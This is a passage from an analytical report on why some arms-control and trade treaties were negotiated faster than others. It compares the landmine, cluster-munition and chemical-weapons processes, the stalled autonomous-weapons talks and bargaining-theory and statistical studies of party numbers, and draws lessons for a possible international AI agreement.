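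The Chemical Weapons Convention had a narrower subject but was much harder to verify, since civilian factories use many of the chemicals that go into weapons. Much of the early work was bilateral. According to India's National Authority, a US–Soviet working group developed several of the convention's building blocks, including inspections and controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make the weapons. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, the talks intensified after the United States introduced a draft in 1984, and sped up late in the decade because chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war. In January 1992 the Conference on Disarmament's member states agreed to "continue and intensify" the negotiations as a priority, according to its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). They adopted the text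 less than eight months later. The talks ran by consensus throughout and the number of states barely changed, so neither can explain why they sped up. The end of the Cold War and a shared wish to finish are more plausible reasons.

### How the Ottawa and Oslo processes moved quickly

Two of the fast treaties began as responses to failure in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October, Canada invited governments that favored a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end of it, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to return and sign a treaty by December 1997.

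Austria supplied a draft, and governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. In June, 97 states declared in Brussels that they would finish a mine ban by the end of the year. The final conference opened in Oslo on 1 September under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and a long delay before some obligations took effect. The other governments refused, the United States withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day without a vote. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

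Norway used much the same method for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. In November 2006, when CCW members again failed to agree on negotiations, Norway announced a separate process. At its first conference, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to agree by the end of 2008 on a treaty banning cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. This commitment settled the treaty's purpose before anyone negotiated its articles, and it led most states opposed to any ban to stay away.

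The governments discussed a draft in Lima in May 2007 and revised it in Vienna and Wellington. A state had to endorse the Wellington declaration to take part fully in the final conference, so delegations arrived in Dublin in May 2008 having already accepted the goal. The rules again allowed a two-thirds vote. The organizers did not have to use it, but it gave hesitant governments a reason to compromise, because none of them could block the text alone. In twelve days, 107 states agreed on a convention.

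The negotiators still made concessions. Several American allies wanted to fight alongside forces that kept cluster munitions, and the convention allows this. It also exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect a single target and to destroy or deactivate itself. But the negotiators did not have to satisfy the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan or Israel, all of which stayed outside the convention.

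The nuclear weapons ban was negotiated even faster. The UN General Assembly authorized the negotiations in December 2016, and 122 states voted for the finished text in July 2017, with one against and one abstaining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, so the conference could leave much of the detail on dismantling and verifying arsenals for later.

### The autonomous weapons talks

The CCW is also the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It now has 128 parties and still works by consensus. Its members held their first meeting of experts on the subject in May 2014. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reports that in December 2021 they agreed to continue talking but did not open negotiations. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, said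 then that the situation resembled the one that led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. CCW members responded with a mandate that ran until 2026 but did not include negotiating a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Procedural disputes also took up time. Russia objected to observers at the 2023 meeting, so delegates held the whole meeting in informal mode, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A United Nations transcript records that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

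Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, several governments proposed firm deadlines. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states voted for a resolution on the subject.

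The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. A clear majority supported the original proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark language that is not agreed. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol," then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Around 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

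The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. A group of government experts will do the work and recommend what legal status the result should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Løvold, who favors a treaty, argues that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because either can veto a later move to binding rules. Both can be right, because the decision allows a treaty but doesn't make one easier to adopt.

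Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favor and about a dozen against, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. On either count, supporters would probably have won a two-thirds vote or come close. By the table's measure, the negotiation time is still zero because the parties have not begun formal talks on a treaty text. But 150 months have passed since their first expert meeting, about as long as the whole negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even if the new work finishes on time, the parties will have spent more than fourteen years producing a document that may not be binding.

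Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to move the talks on autonomous weapons elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said treaties can take 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine's account of a report in *The Guardian*. The Oslo process took that long from its first conference to the final text. A similar process could probably produce a treaty on autonomous weapons well before the end of 2028.

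Voting would not remove the disagreement, though. The Russian delegation objected to the word "negotiate," and a majority that outvoted Russia could not make it sign. An outside process might also lose other important states. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all argued for a non-binding agreement in Geneva, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The same report lists China and European and NATO states in general as open to a new protocol, so it is hard to tell how firm these positions are. The consensus rule may have hidden a choice that those states would have had to make openly in a vote.

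### Who must ratify before a treaty takes effect

Negotiators can overcome a veto over a treaty's text and still let holdouts block its entry into force. They did so with the Comprehensive Test Ban, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. The list covers states that took part in the Conference on Disarmament's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. It was meant to include every state with the technical base for a nuclear weapon. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted it to include India, Pakistan and Israel.

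India opposed the treaty and resented the pressure to join it. In August 1996 it blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The vote bypassed India's objection, but India remained on the treaty's list of 44.

More than 170 states have since ratified the test ban, but it is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. After Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed but had no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Each can point to the others as a reason to wait. The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring network operates, and North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since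 1998. But the legal ban and the on-site inspections cannot start until all nine have ratified.

Most of the other large treaties needed only a set number of ratifications: 30 for cluster munitions, 40 for landmines, 50 for the nuclear ban and 65 for chemical weapons. This rule prevents any one state from blocking a treaty, but it may let the treaty begin without the states that matter most. Hungary became the sixty-fifth state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1996, which guaranteed that the treaty would take effect the following April. The US Senate, under pressure not to miss the start, consented five days before it, but Russia did not join until November.

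The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Large consumers had to take part, but the rule did not name any country whose ratification was required. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. An AI agreement could similarly require ratification from states that together host a given share of the computing power used to train frontier models. That would work less well if two states hosted nearly all of it, since each would then have a veto.

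### Speed with the constrained states, or without them

A treaty can be negotiated quickly because the states that would have to change their behavior agree on terms, or because most of those states are absent. The three fastest large treaties in the table were quick for the second reason. Most of the participating states had little to give up, so these negotiation times are not evidence that a hundred states can quickly agree to limit a powerful weapon.

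Supporters of such treaties reply that the treaties can still influence outsiders. After the landmine ban, open trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, and several large states that refused to sign stopped exporting them. But members next to an unconstrained rival may leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention that March. The Chemical Weapons Convention took far longer to negotiate, but it has 193 parties, and the United States and Russia destroyed the very large stockpiles they had declared. For frontier AI, a convention among a hundred states without the United States and China might take a year to negotiate, but it would restrain few of the systems that worry its supporters.

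The small-group treaties are better precedents for a quick agreement that includes the states it would constrain. The five powers in Washington owned most of the world's battleships, and they agreed in under three months to limit them. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference with a detailed plan that named ships to scrap, which gave the others a specific offer to answer. Battleships were also expensive, easy to count and difficult to hide. The treaty was quick partly because it left out limits on total tonnage for cruisers and submarines, on which the same governments failed to agree.

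Twenty-three states negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in only 20 months, even though it limited tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters across a continent and included on-site inspections. START I, with two parties and similar inspections, took 109 months. The European talks had advantages that an AI negotiation might not. The states began as members of two alliances, so there were fewer separate positions than delegations. They could also learn from the fifteen years of failed talks in Vienna. And the Soviet Union had already announced large withdrawals from eastern Europe, where communist governments were falling during the talks.

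## Why would fewer parties agree faster, and when do they not?

Fewer parties should agree faster because they have fewer interests to reconcile, fewer members able to block the text, and less trouble punishing anyone who breaks the deal. A large group can avoid much of the extra delay by working through blocs, a chair or a small leading core. Two rivals can face delays that have little to do with the number of parties, which helps explain why START I took much longer than a European treaty with similar inspections and more than twenty parties.

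### Counting the pairs

Any two parties to a negotiation may want conflicting things, and a group of n parties contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Each party can pair with n−1 others, but n(n−1) counts every pair twice, so it is divided by two. The last column of the table shows how many parties a chair must consult in each round if everyone comments on a single draft.

| Parties | Pairs | Parties a chair consults per round |
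|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 190 | 17,955 | 190 |

Going from 5 parties to 20 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190. The extra pairs make it harder to trade concessions. Two parties can answer one concession with another, but Touval (1989) points out in *Multilateral Negotiation* that in a larger group, a concession to one party may hurt a third. He adds that in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, the issues were so complex that negotiators sometimes did not know they had received a concession.

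The number of pairs overstates how much negotiating is needed, though, because many pairs have nothing to argue about. Touval notes that some governments join a negotiation mainly for status and tend to go along with what the more interested ones arrange. Governments also form coalitions, as at the Law of the Sea conference, where they negotiated largely as a few overlapping groups.

Suppose 190 states form ten blocs of 19. Each bloc has 171 internal pairs, and the ten blocs make 45 pairs with one another, for a total of 1,755, about a tenth of the 17,955 pairs among 190 separate states. But a bloc that has struggled to agree on a position may refuse to reopen it. Touval cites the commodity trade talks, where the developing countries' coalition, the Group of 77, negotiated rigidly because compromise threatened its unity.

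A chair's text reduces the load further. The chair or another mediator writes one draft, asks each party what it would need changed, and revises the draft until everyone can accept it. Negotiators used this method at the Law of the Sea conference and in the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. It works only if the parties already accept the basic framework, so it helps more with settling the details of a deal than with deciding whether to have one.

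The number of negotiations a problem requires also matters. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, assume that a negotiation becomes more costly as countries join, but that the cost grows more slowly than the number of pairs. One negotiation among 100 countries would then cost much less than 4,950 bilateral ones. But a uniform treaty has to offer every member the terms that the most reluctant one requires. Suppose nine countries would each join for a payment of 1 and a tenth would join only for 10. A uniform offer costs 100 and separate offers cost 19, but the separate offers take ten negotiations, so they are cheaper overall only if each negotiation costs less than 9. Bilateral talks are therefore most attractive when one or two are enough.

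### Each new party is a possible veto

When everyone must agree, each added party is one more that can refuse. The next table shows the chance that all parties accept a given text, assuming each decides independently and is equally likely to accept.

| Parties | Each 99% likely to accept | Each 95% likely | Each 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
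| 190 | 15% | 0.006% | practically 0 |

If each party is 95 percent likely to accept a text, and negotiators replace each failed text with another that has the same chances, two parties need 1.1 texts on average and twenty parties need 2.8. But willingness also matters. Two rivals who are each only 50 percent likely to accept a text have a 25 percent chance of agreement, which is lower than the chance for twenty parties at 95 percent.

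Governments watch each other closely, so their decisions are not independent, and one government's decision can help predict another's. If the 190 states in the last row decided as ten blocs, each with a 95 percent chance of accepting, the chance of agreement would rise from almost nothing to 60 percent. Touval also finds that many governments dislike being isolated and may drop an objection once nearly everyone else has agreed.

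The dependence can also work against agreement, because a government whose consent is the last one missing can demand major concessions in return. In 1975, Romania, Malta and Turkey held up the 35-state Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe until the others accepted their proposals. Malta won concessions at these meetings even when the others threatened to exclude it.

The other parties cannot easily tell whether a holdout needs the concession it demands or is bluffing. Using a mathematical model of treaty talks, Cope and Morrow (2021), in *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, find that governments will reveal how they would like to trade one issue against another, but not the minimum terms they need to ratify.

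Large groups can get around a holdout by leaving out the disputed issue, letting a government record a reservation, or choosing wording that each side can read differently. These methods save time, but vague wording may only postpone the dispute, and a reservation does little to help if the agreement needs the objecting government's cooperation.

### Punishing a party that cheats

The prisoners' dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, illustrates the difficulty of enforcing a deal among many parties. Two suspects would both do well if they stayed silent, but each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If they expect to face the same choice repeatedly, each can punish cheating by playing tit-for-tat, which means staying silent for as long as the other does and confessing in reply to a confession.

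Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, imagines twenty prisoners, any one of whom could get all the others convicted by confessing. A prisoner who confesses to punish one cheat also punishes eighteen others who did nothing wrong, and they may then stop cooperating too. Oye sees a similar problem in the alliances of 1914, when retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all of them. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or cannot reliably detect cheating.

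Enforcement affects speed because it affects whether governments negotiate in earnest. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. They may instead talk about ways to monitor it, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all.

Institutions can help a large group punish the right party. Oye's example is CoCom, the committee through which Japan and NATO members coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet Union. Its list of prohibited goods defined what counted as a violation, so members had no cause to retaliate over anything else. Oye writes that Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in the same collection of essays, suggest that such institutions can reinforce reciprocity between governments.

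Touval thinks trust may be less of a problem in large groups, because a cheat harms each of the others less and faces the displeasure of all of them. That is plausible for trade, where one country's tariff does each partner only a little harm. It is less convincing for dangerous technology because, as Oye notes, a single supplier can defeat an embargo by selling the target what it needs.

A large group can also let a few members settle the main terms. Touval says consensus often begins with a small core of the most interested parties, who agree among themselves and then win over the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted several arms agreements together, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, before a larger UN disarmament committee adopted them. At Rambouillet in November 1975, the leaders of six countries agreed on new exchange-rate arrangements that France and the United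 States had already negotiated.

Such cases make it harder to compare bilateral and multilateral speed, because part of a multilateral treaty may be a bilateral bargain. A core group also agrees faster by postponing some of the difficulty. Oye warns that a deal among fewer parties usually brings smaller gains and harms outsiders, who may try to undermine it.

### Why two parties may hold out

Two parties have only one pair of interests to reconcile, but they can spend a long time arguing over who should give way. Cooperation theorists had generally argued that governments cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because they have more to lose from cheating. Fearon accepts this but points out that caring about the future also gives governments more reason to bargain hard over the terms, since any advantage written into a treaty that lasts for decades will last as long.

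His model has two governments and two possible treaties. Both would rather have either treaty than none, but each prefers a different one. They hold out until one gives way. The average delay, unless one side gives way at the start, is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]) years.

The first government receives x each year under the treaty it prefers and y under the other, while the second government receives 1 − x or 1 − y. In each year without a treaty, the first government loses c₁ and the second loses c₂. The discount rate r measures how much less the governments value a benefit for each year they must wait for it.

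In one of Fearon's examples, each of two governments receives 1 a year from its preferred treaty and 0 from the other, and loses 5 a year while there is no treaty. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 today, so a government gains 10 if the other concedes and loses 5 for each year it holds out. It breaks even by waiting if the other has about a 4 percent chance of conceding each month. If both concede at that rate, the average delay is one year.

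The first row below is Fearon's example, and each of the others changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon's example | 12 months | 63% |
| Discount rate of 5%, not 10% | 24 months | 39% |
| Each side loses 1 a year without a treaty, not 5 | 60 months | 18% |
| Treaties give the first side 0.6 or 0.4, not 1 or 0 | about 2 months | over 99% |

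Halving the discount rate doubles the value of winning but doesn't change how much each side loses by waiting a year, so both sides hold out longer. By the same reasoning, governments should settle sooner if the benefits of cooperating won't last long. An AI agreement meant to last only until the next generation of chips might be easier to reach than one that fixed the balance between two powers for decades.

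The numbers show the direction of each effect but cannot forecast real negotiations. They describe the slowest outcome the model allows, and in other outcomes one side may give way at once. The model also permits only two treaties, although real negotiators can usually agree on something in between. When compromise is possible and each side knows how much delay hurts the other, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Governments rarely know that much, so one that can tolerate delay may hold out to prove it. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory does not settle whether patience still causes longer delays in this more realistic setting.

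Fearon finds the same reasoning in the early Cold War. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining advantage for little in return. Fearon interprets this as a decision to hold out for better terms. Matthew Evangelista, whose study Fearon discusses, concludes instead that most American officials preferred the risks of an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with Moscow. More harmful delays might have brought agreement sooner if Fearon is right, but not if Evangelista is right, because there was then no acceptable deal to reach.

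Governments in larger groups also hold out for better terms, but the others may go ahead without them, which can't happen in two-sided talks. During negotiations over the Single European Act, which deepened the European Community's common market, France and Germany hinted at a separate free trade area when talks with Britain stalled. Fearon says the risk of exclusion works much like a higher discount rate. As a rough illustration, adding a 10 percent annual risk of exclusion to his 10 percent discount rate would cut the average delay from twelve months to six. However, the threat of exclusion works only on parties the others can do without. In a US–China agreement on AI, neither side could exclude the other, even if ten smaller states joined the talks.

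### What else slows two rivals

A multilateral negotiation usually includes parties who can mediate. A chair or a less committed government can carry proposals between opponents without being invited in. At the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina, Britain mediated between its Western allies and the Communist side even though it wasn't neutral. It had influence because the Communist governments wanted to avoid American military intervention, which Britain was reluctant to support. Two rivals negotiating alone must first agree to bring in a mediator, as Egypt and Israel did with the United States.

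More parties also create more possible trades. Two parties can trade only if each has something the other wants, although they can bring in other issues to widen the choice. Suppose A wants something from B but has nothing B values. In what Touval calls circular barter, C may be able to satisfy B, D may be able to satisfy C, and A may have what D wants.

Domestic politics also delays agreement. Each government has to reach terms that the other will accept and that its own legislature, military and ruling party will tolerate. Political scientists, following Robert Putnam, call this a two-level game. Even two-party talks therefore depend on at least four decisions, one by each government and one by the domestic groups behind it. If each decision has an independent 80 percent chance of being yes, the chance of agreement is 41 percent, compared with 64 percent if only the two governments count.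 Fearon adds that changing an offer can be politically difficult for leaders who had to build support for the previous one among agencies and interest groups at home.

Domestic vetoes alone do not make bilateral talks slower, because more parties mean more vetoes. But one reluctant legislature can block a two-party treaty, while a large treaty can often take effect without that country. A negotiator may also exaggerate the opposition at home to win better terms, and the other side has trouble detecting the bluff, the same problem Cope and Morrow describe.

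Inspections create a more basic conflict between transparency and security. Each side needs to see enough to catch cheating, but what it sees may help it copy a weapon or plan an attack. When Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that American inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The 1963 test ban avoided this conflict by leaving out underground tests. Satellites later eased it for SALT I by letting each side count missile launchers without entering the other's territory.

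This problem comes from the parties' rivalry and what is being inspected, so adding parties would not remove it. It might make it worse, since more governments could learn the secrets, unless the parties trusted a neutral inspectorate to protect them. Any AI agreement that relied on access to data centers or models would face the same problem, however many states signed it.

### When each effect should dominate

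Each explanation makes a different prediction about when talks will be slow.

| Source of delay | Talks should be slowest when | Effect of adding parties |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of interests | There are many issues and few stable blocs | Large, but smaller with a chair's text |
| Vetoes | The rules require consensus | Large, with much of the delay near the end |
| Weak enforcement | One violator can ruin the deal for everyone | Large, unless the group can punish cheats selectively |
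| Holding out for better terms | The deal will last, the terms differ widely and waiting is cheap | Small, or even helpful if the others can exclude a holdout |
| Domestic approval | Every party must ratify and opposition at home is strong | Large if all must ratify, smaller if some can stay out |
| Inspection | Outsiders cannot detect cheating from a distance | Small |

Two parties should therefore have the clearest speed advantage when the subject is narrow, each can monitor the other without on-site inspections, and delay hurts both. A larger group has the best chance of agreeing as quickly when its members form a few blocs, a chair controls the draft, and no member can block the text alone. Bilateral talks are hardest when patient rivals seek a lasting agreement that requires intrusive inspection.

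Some of these predictions conflict. In *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, Häge used a computer simulation of negotiators forming coalitions. More negotiators and greater patience both lengthened the simulated talks, as the pair count and Fearon's model predict. But differences in what the negotiators wanted had only a marginal effect, whereas in Fearon's model a wider gap between the two treaties causes a longer delay. Data on real negotiations could show which result is closer to the truth, if researchers can measure how far apart the parties were when they began.

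A fair test would compare talks on similar subjects with similar verification but different numbers of parties. It would also need to include talks that failed and subjects on which governments never opened talks. Fearon warns that governments tend to negotiate seriously only where they expect they can enforce the result. A study limited to completed treaties could therefore make enforcement look unimportant, because it would leave out the cases where enforcement mattered most.

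## What do statistical studies say about numbers and speed?

Trade talks and European Union lawmaking tend to take longer when more states take part. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect, and most of their evidence comes from trade rather than arms control. The agenda and how long an agreement is meant to last can affect the length of talks as much as adding a few parties.

### How much extra parties slow trade talks

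*Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) gives the most direct estimate. It covers 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, using news reports to find the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they announced a deal. The average gap was 28 months. Governments usually reached a deal weeks or months before signing it, so this measure differs slightly from negotiation time in the earlier tables.

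They analyzed the dates with a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long things last. Each time a negotiation concludes, the model compares it with all the others that were still going after the same length of time. If the ones that conclude tend to have fewer parties, the model estimates a lower chance of conclusion for larger groups.

The result is a hazard ratio, the number by which a factor multiplies the chance, at any given moment, that ongoing talks will conclude. Moser and Rose estimate that, other things equal, this chance is proportional to n^(−0.642), where n is the number of parties. Going from two parties to four therefore multiplies it by about 0.64, and going from two to twenty multiplies it by about 0.23. If 5 percent of two-party talks that had already lasted two years finished in the following month, about 3.2 percent of four-party talks and 1.1 percent of twenty-party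 talks of the same age would finish in that month.

The last column below, calculated from the same ratios, shows how many talks would have finished by the time half of the two-party talks had.

| Parties | Hazard ratio compared with two parties | 95% range | Finished when half of two-party talks have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | 50% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.70–0.85 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.54–0.76 | 36% |
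| 10 | 0.36 | 0.24–0.54 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.13–0.41 | 15% |

Talks between countries in different regions were also about half as likely to conclude at any given moment as talks within one region. That effect is as large as the effect of nearly tripling the number of parties. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. If the pattern held outside trade, a US–China negotiation would be faster because it has only two parties, but spanning two regions would offset some of that advantage.

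Bilateral talks may be quick only because two is the smallest possible number of parties. When Moser and Rose classified agreements only as bilateral or larger, instead of counting partners, bilateral talks were about 2.8 times as likely to conclude at any given moment. When they included both measures in the same model, the bilateral advantage shrank and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

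Another of their checks, which added controls for agreements that involved the United States, the European Union or another trade bloc, weakens the main result somewhat. The estimate for the number of partners shrank only modestly, from −0.642 to −0.504, but its margin of error nearly tripled, and it too became indistinguishable from zero. Moser and Rose call their results robust, which describes the size of the estimate better than its precision.

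*Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016), a larger study, found a much smaller effect. It examined 198 trade negotiations since 1990, which took about 30 months on average from start to signature. Each additional member state lengthened the talks by about 2 percent. On that estimate, talks among twenty countries would take about 48 percent longer than talks between two. Moser and Rose's estimate implies that they would take more than four times as long, if the chance of concluding is the same every month.

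Part of the gap may come from what each study held constant. Lechner and Wüthrich controlled for how far an agreement went beyond its members' earlier treaties and how much flexibility it allowed, so some of the delay that Moser and Rose attribute to numbers may come from harder agendas. But Lechner and Wüthrich assumed that a fiftieth country has the same percentage effect as a third. Their largest group had 91 members, and a few groups of that size could lower the estimate.

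The two studies also treat time differently. A Cox model assumes that a factor has the same proportional effect early and late in the talks. Moser and Rose tested this assumption and found no problem with it, but Lechner and Wüthrich found that several factors in their data violated it, so they used another model. The assumption matters here because vetoes should cause much of their delay near the end of talks, and a single ratio would hide that pattern.

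Two-party talks also vary widely around the average. In Lechner and Wüthrich's data, the shortest trade negotiation, between India and Sri Lanka, took 26 days, and the longest, between Australia and South Korea, took almost fourteen years.

### The rounds of world trade talks

Moser and Rose became interested in the number of negotiating parties because of the Doha round, the world trade talks that began in 2001 and were still unfinished when they wrote. They list nine rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

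| Round | Began | Ended | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Apr 1947 | Oct 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | Apr 1949 | Aug 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | Sept 1950 | Apr 1951 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | Jan 1955 | May 1956 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | Sept 1960 | July 1962 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | May 1964 | June 1967 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | Sept 1973 | Nov 1979 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | Sept 1986 | Apr 1994 | 123 | 91 |
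| Doha | Nov 2001 | Unfinished in 2012 | 153 | over 123 |

Moser and Rose write that trade rounds grew consistently longer as the number of participants rose, but the early rounds do not fit this pattern. Torquay had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next two rounds had 26 each and took 16 and 22 months. A round's date predicts its length slightly better than its number of participants does, because every round after the second took longer than the one before. Later rounds also moved beyond tariffs into harder subjects such as services. Nine rounds are too few to separate the effect of more participants from that of a longer agenda.

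Torquay's speed may be partly due to its method. *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, a study of declassified GATT records, describes connected bilateral bargains inside a multilateral forum. Under GATT's rules, a tariff cut offered to one member also applied to the others, and governments did not have to balance their concessions strictly within each pair. Thirty-eight parties form 703 pairs, but pairs can bargain at the same time. A large negotiation can therefore be fairly quick if its subject, like tariffs, divides easily into many small deals. A cap on AI training probably would not divide this way, because each country's willingness to accept one depends on whether its rivals do.

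### What happened as the European Union grew

The European Union offers a different kind of evidence because its membership has grown while the same institutions kept passing laws. In *Too big to run?*, Hertz and Leuffen (2011) applied Cox models to EU directives, which are laws that member states must put into effect. They argue that each enlargement makes decisions harder to organize and therefore slower. According to Häge, their results and most earlier research support this.

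Häge's own computer simulation of coalition building, described above, suggests why numbers might matter even when states can vote. His simulated governments first try to join a blocking minority, a coalition large enough to stop a decision, so that the others have to take their views into account. Because a decision needs 72 percent of the members, two members can block it in a group of six, but blocking takes nine in a group of thirty. A coalition of nine takes longer to assemble. The simulated talks lengthened almost linearly as membership grew from six to thirty.

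This explanation does not apply to agreements that need everyone's consent, because any state can already block them alone. Häge limits his model to majority voting for that reason. He expects uncertainty about what each government would accept to matter much more under unanimity. Any two-party agreement requires unanimity, so we can infer little from his simulation about how long two rivals would take to agree.

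Wide disagreement among governments did little to slow decisions in the simulation because governments could usually form a blocking coalition with others whose views were close to their own. The studies of actual EU laws that Häge reviews find that wide disagreement does slow decisions. He doubts those findings because researchers measured governments' preferences indirectly or too broadly, and he calls for data on each proposal. The same research finds that majority voting speeds decisions up and that a stronger role for the European Parliament slows them down.

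### Agenda, novelty and the life of the deal

The term governments choose for an agreement appears to affect how long they bargain over it. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, studied a random sample of international agreements on different subjects. Bargaining lasted twice as long for agreements without a fixed term as for those that had one or were otherwise short-term. This fits Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer.

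The comparison does not prove that adding an expiry date would halve the length of a given negotiation, because governments may choose short terms for minor or uncontroversial subjects, which would be quick to settle anyway. Still, an expiry date is one of the few features in these studies that negotiators can change at will, though they must bargain again when the term ends.

Flexible agreements also seem to take less time to negotiate. Trade agreements often let a member suspend its obligations temporarily, for example to protect an industry from a surge of imports. Lechner and Wüthrich scored these escape clauses on a scale from zero to five, and each extra point was associated with talks about 11 percent shorter. They also scored how strictly the agreement limited the use of such clauses, and each extra point on that scale was associated with talks about 19 percent longer. In an AI agreement,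 an escape clause might speed up the talks but would also make the limits less reliable.

Lechner and Wüthrich mainly studied which subjects cause delay. They compared each new agreement with its members' earlier trade agreements and calculated the share of provisions on which members had to go further than before. Democracies generally finished sooner than autocracies, perhaps because elected leaders wanted results before the next vote. For an agreement that required new commitments on 10 percent of provisions, the model predicted that negotiations would take 985 days for a group at the midpoint of a 20-point democracy scale and 789 days for a more democratic group. The advantage disappeared when 19 percent or more of provisions required new commitments, which was the case in about a third of the agreements.

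Services, investment, intellectual property and product standards caused particular trouble for democracies. The first three also stood out in a later version of the analysis, but standards did not. These subjects affect domestic regulation more than tariffs do, and their consequences are harder for voters to judge. Rules on how companies train AI models would raise the same difficulty.

Inexperience also slowed the talks, which took about 64 percent longer when at least one country was negotiating its first trade agreement. By Lechner and Wüthrich's estimates, that is a larger effect than increasing the number of parties from two to twenty. The United States and China have never negotiated binding limits on AI with each other, so nearly every provision of such an agreement would be new to both. A first agreement on a narrow subject could give later negotiators a text to copy, as START I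 did for New START.

The strength of an agreement's enforcement rules had no clear effect on how long the talks lasted. For the reason Fearon gives, though, an effect could exist and not show up in a sample of completed agreements.

### Does having two parties help with ratification?

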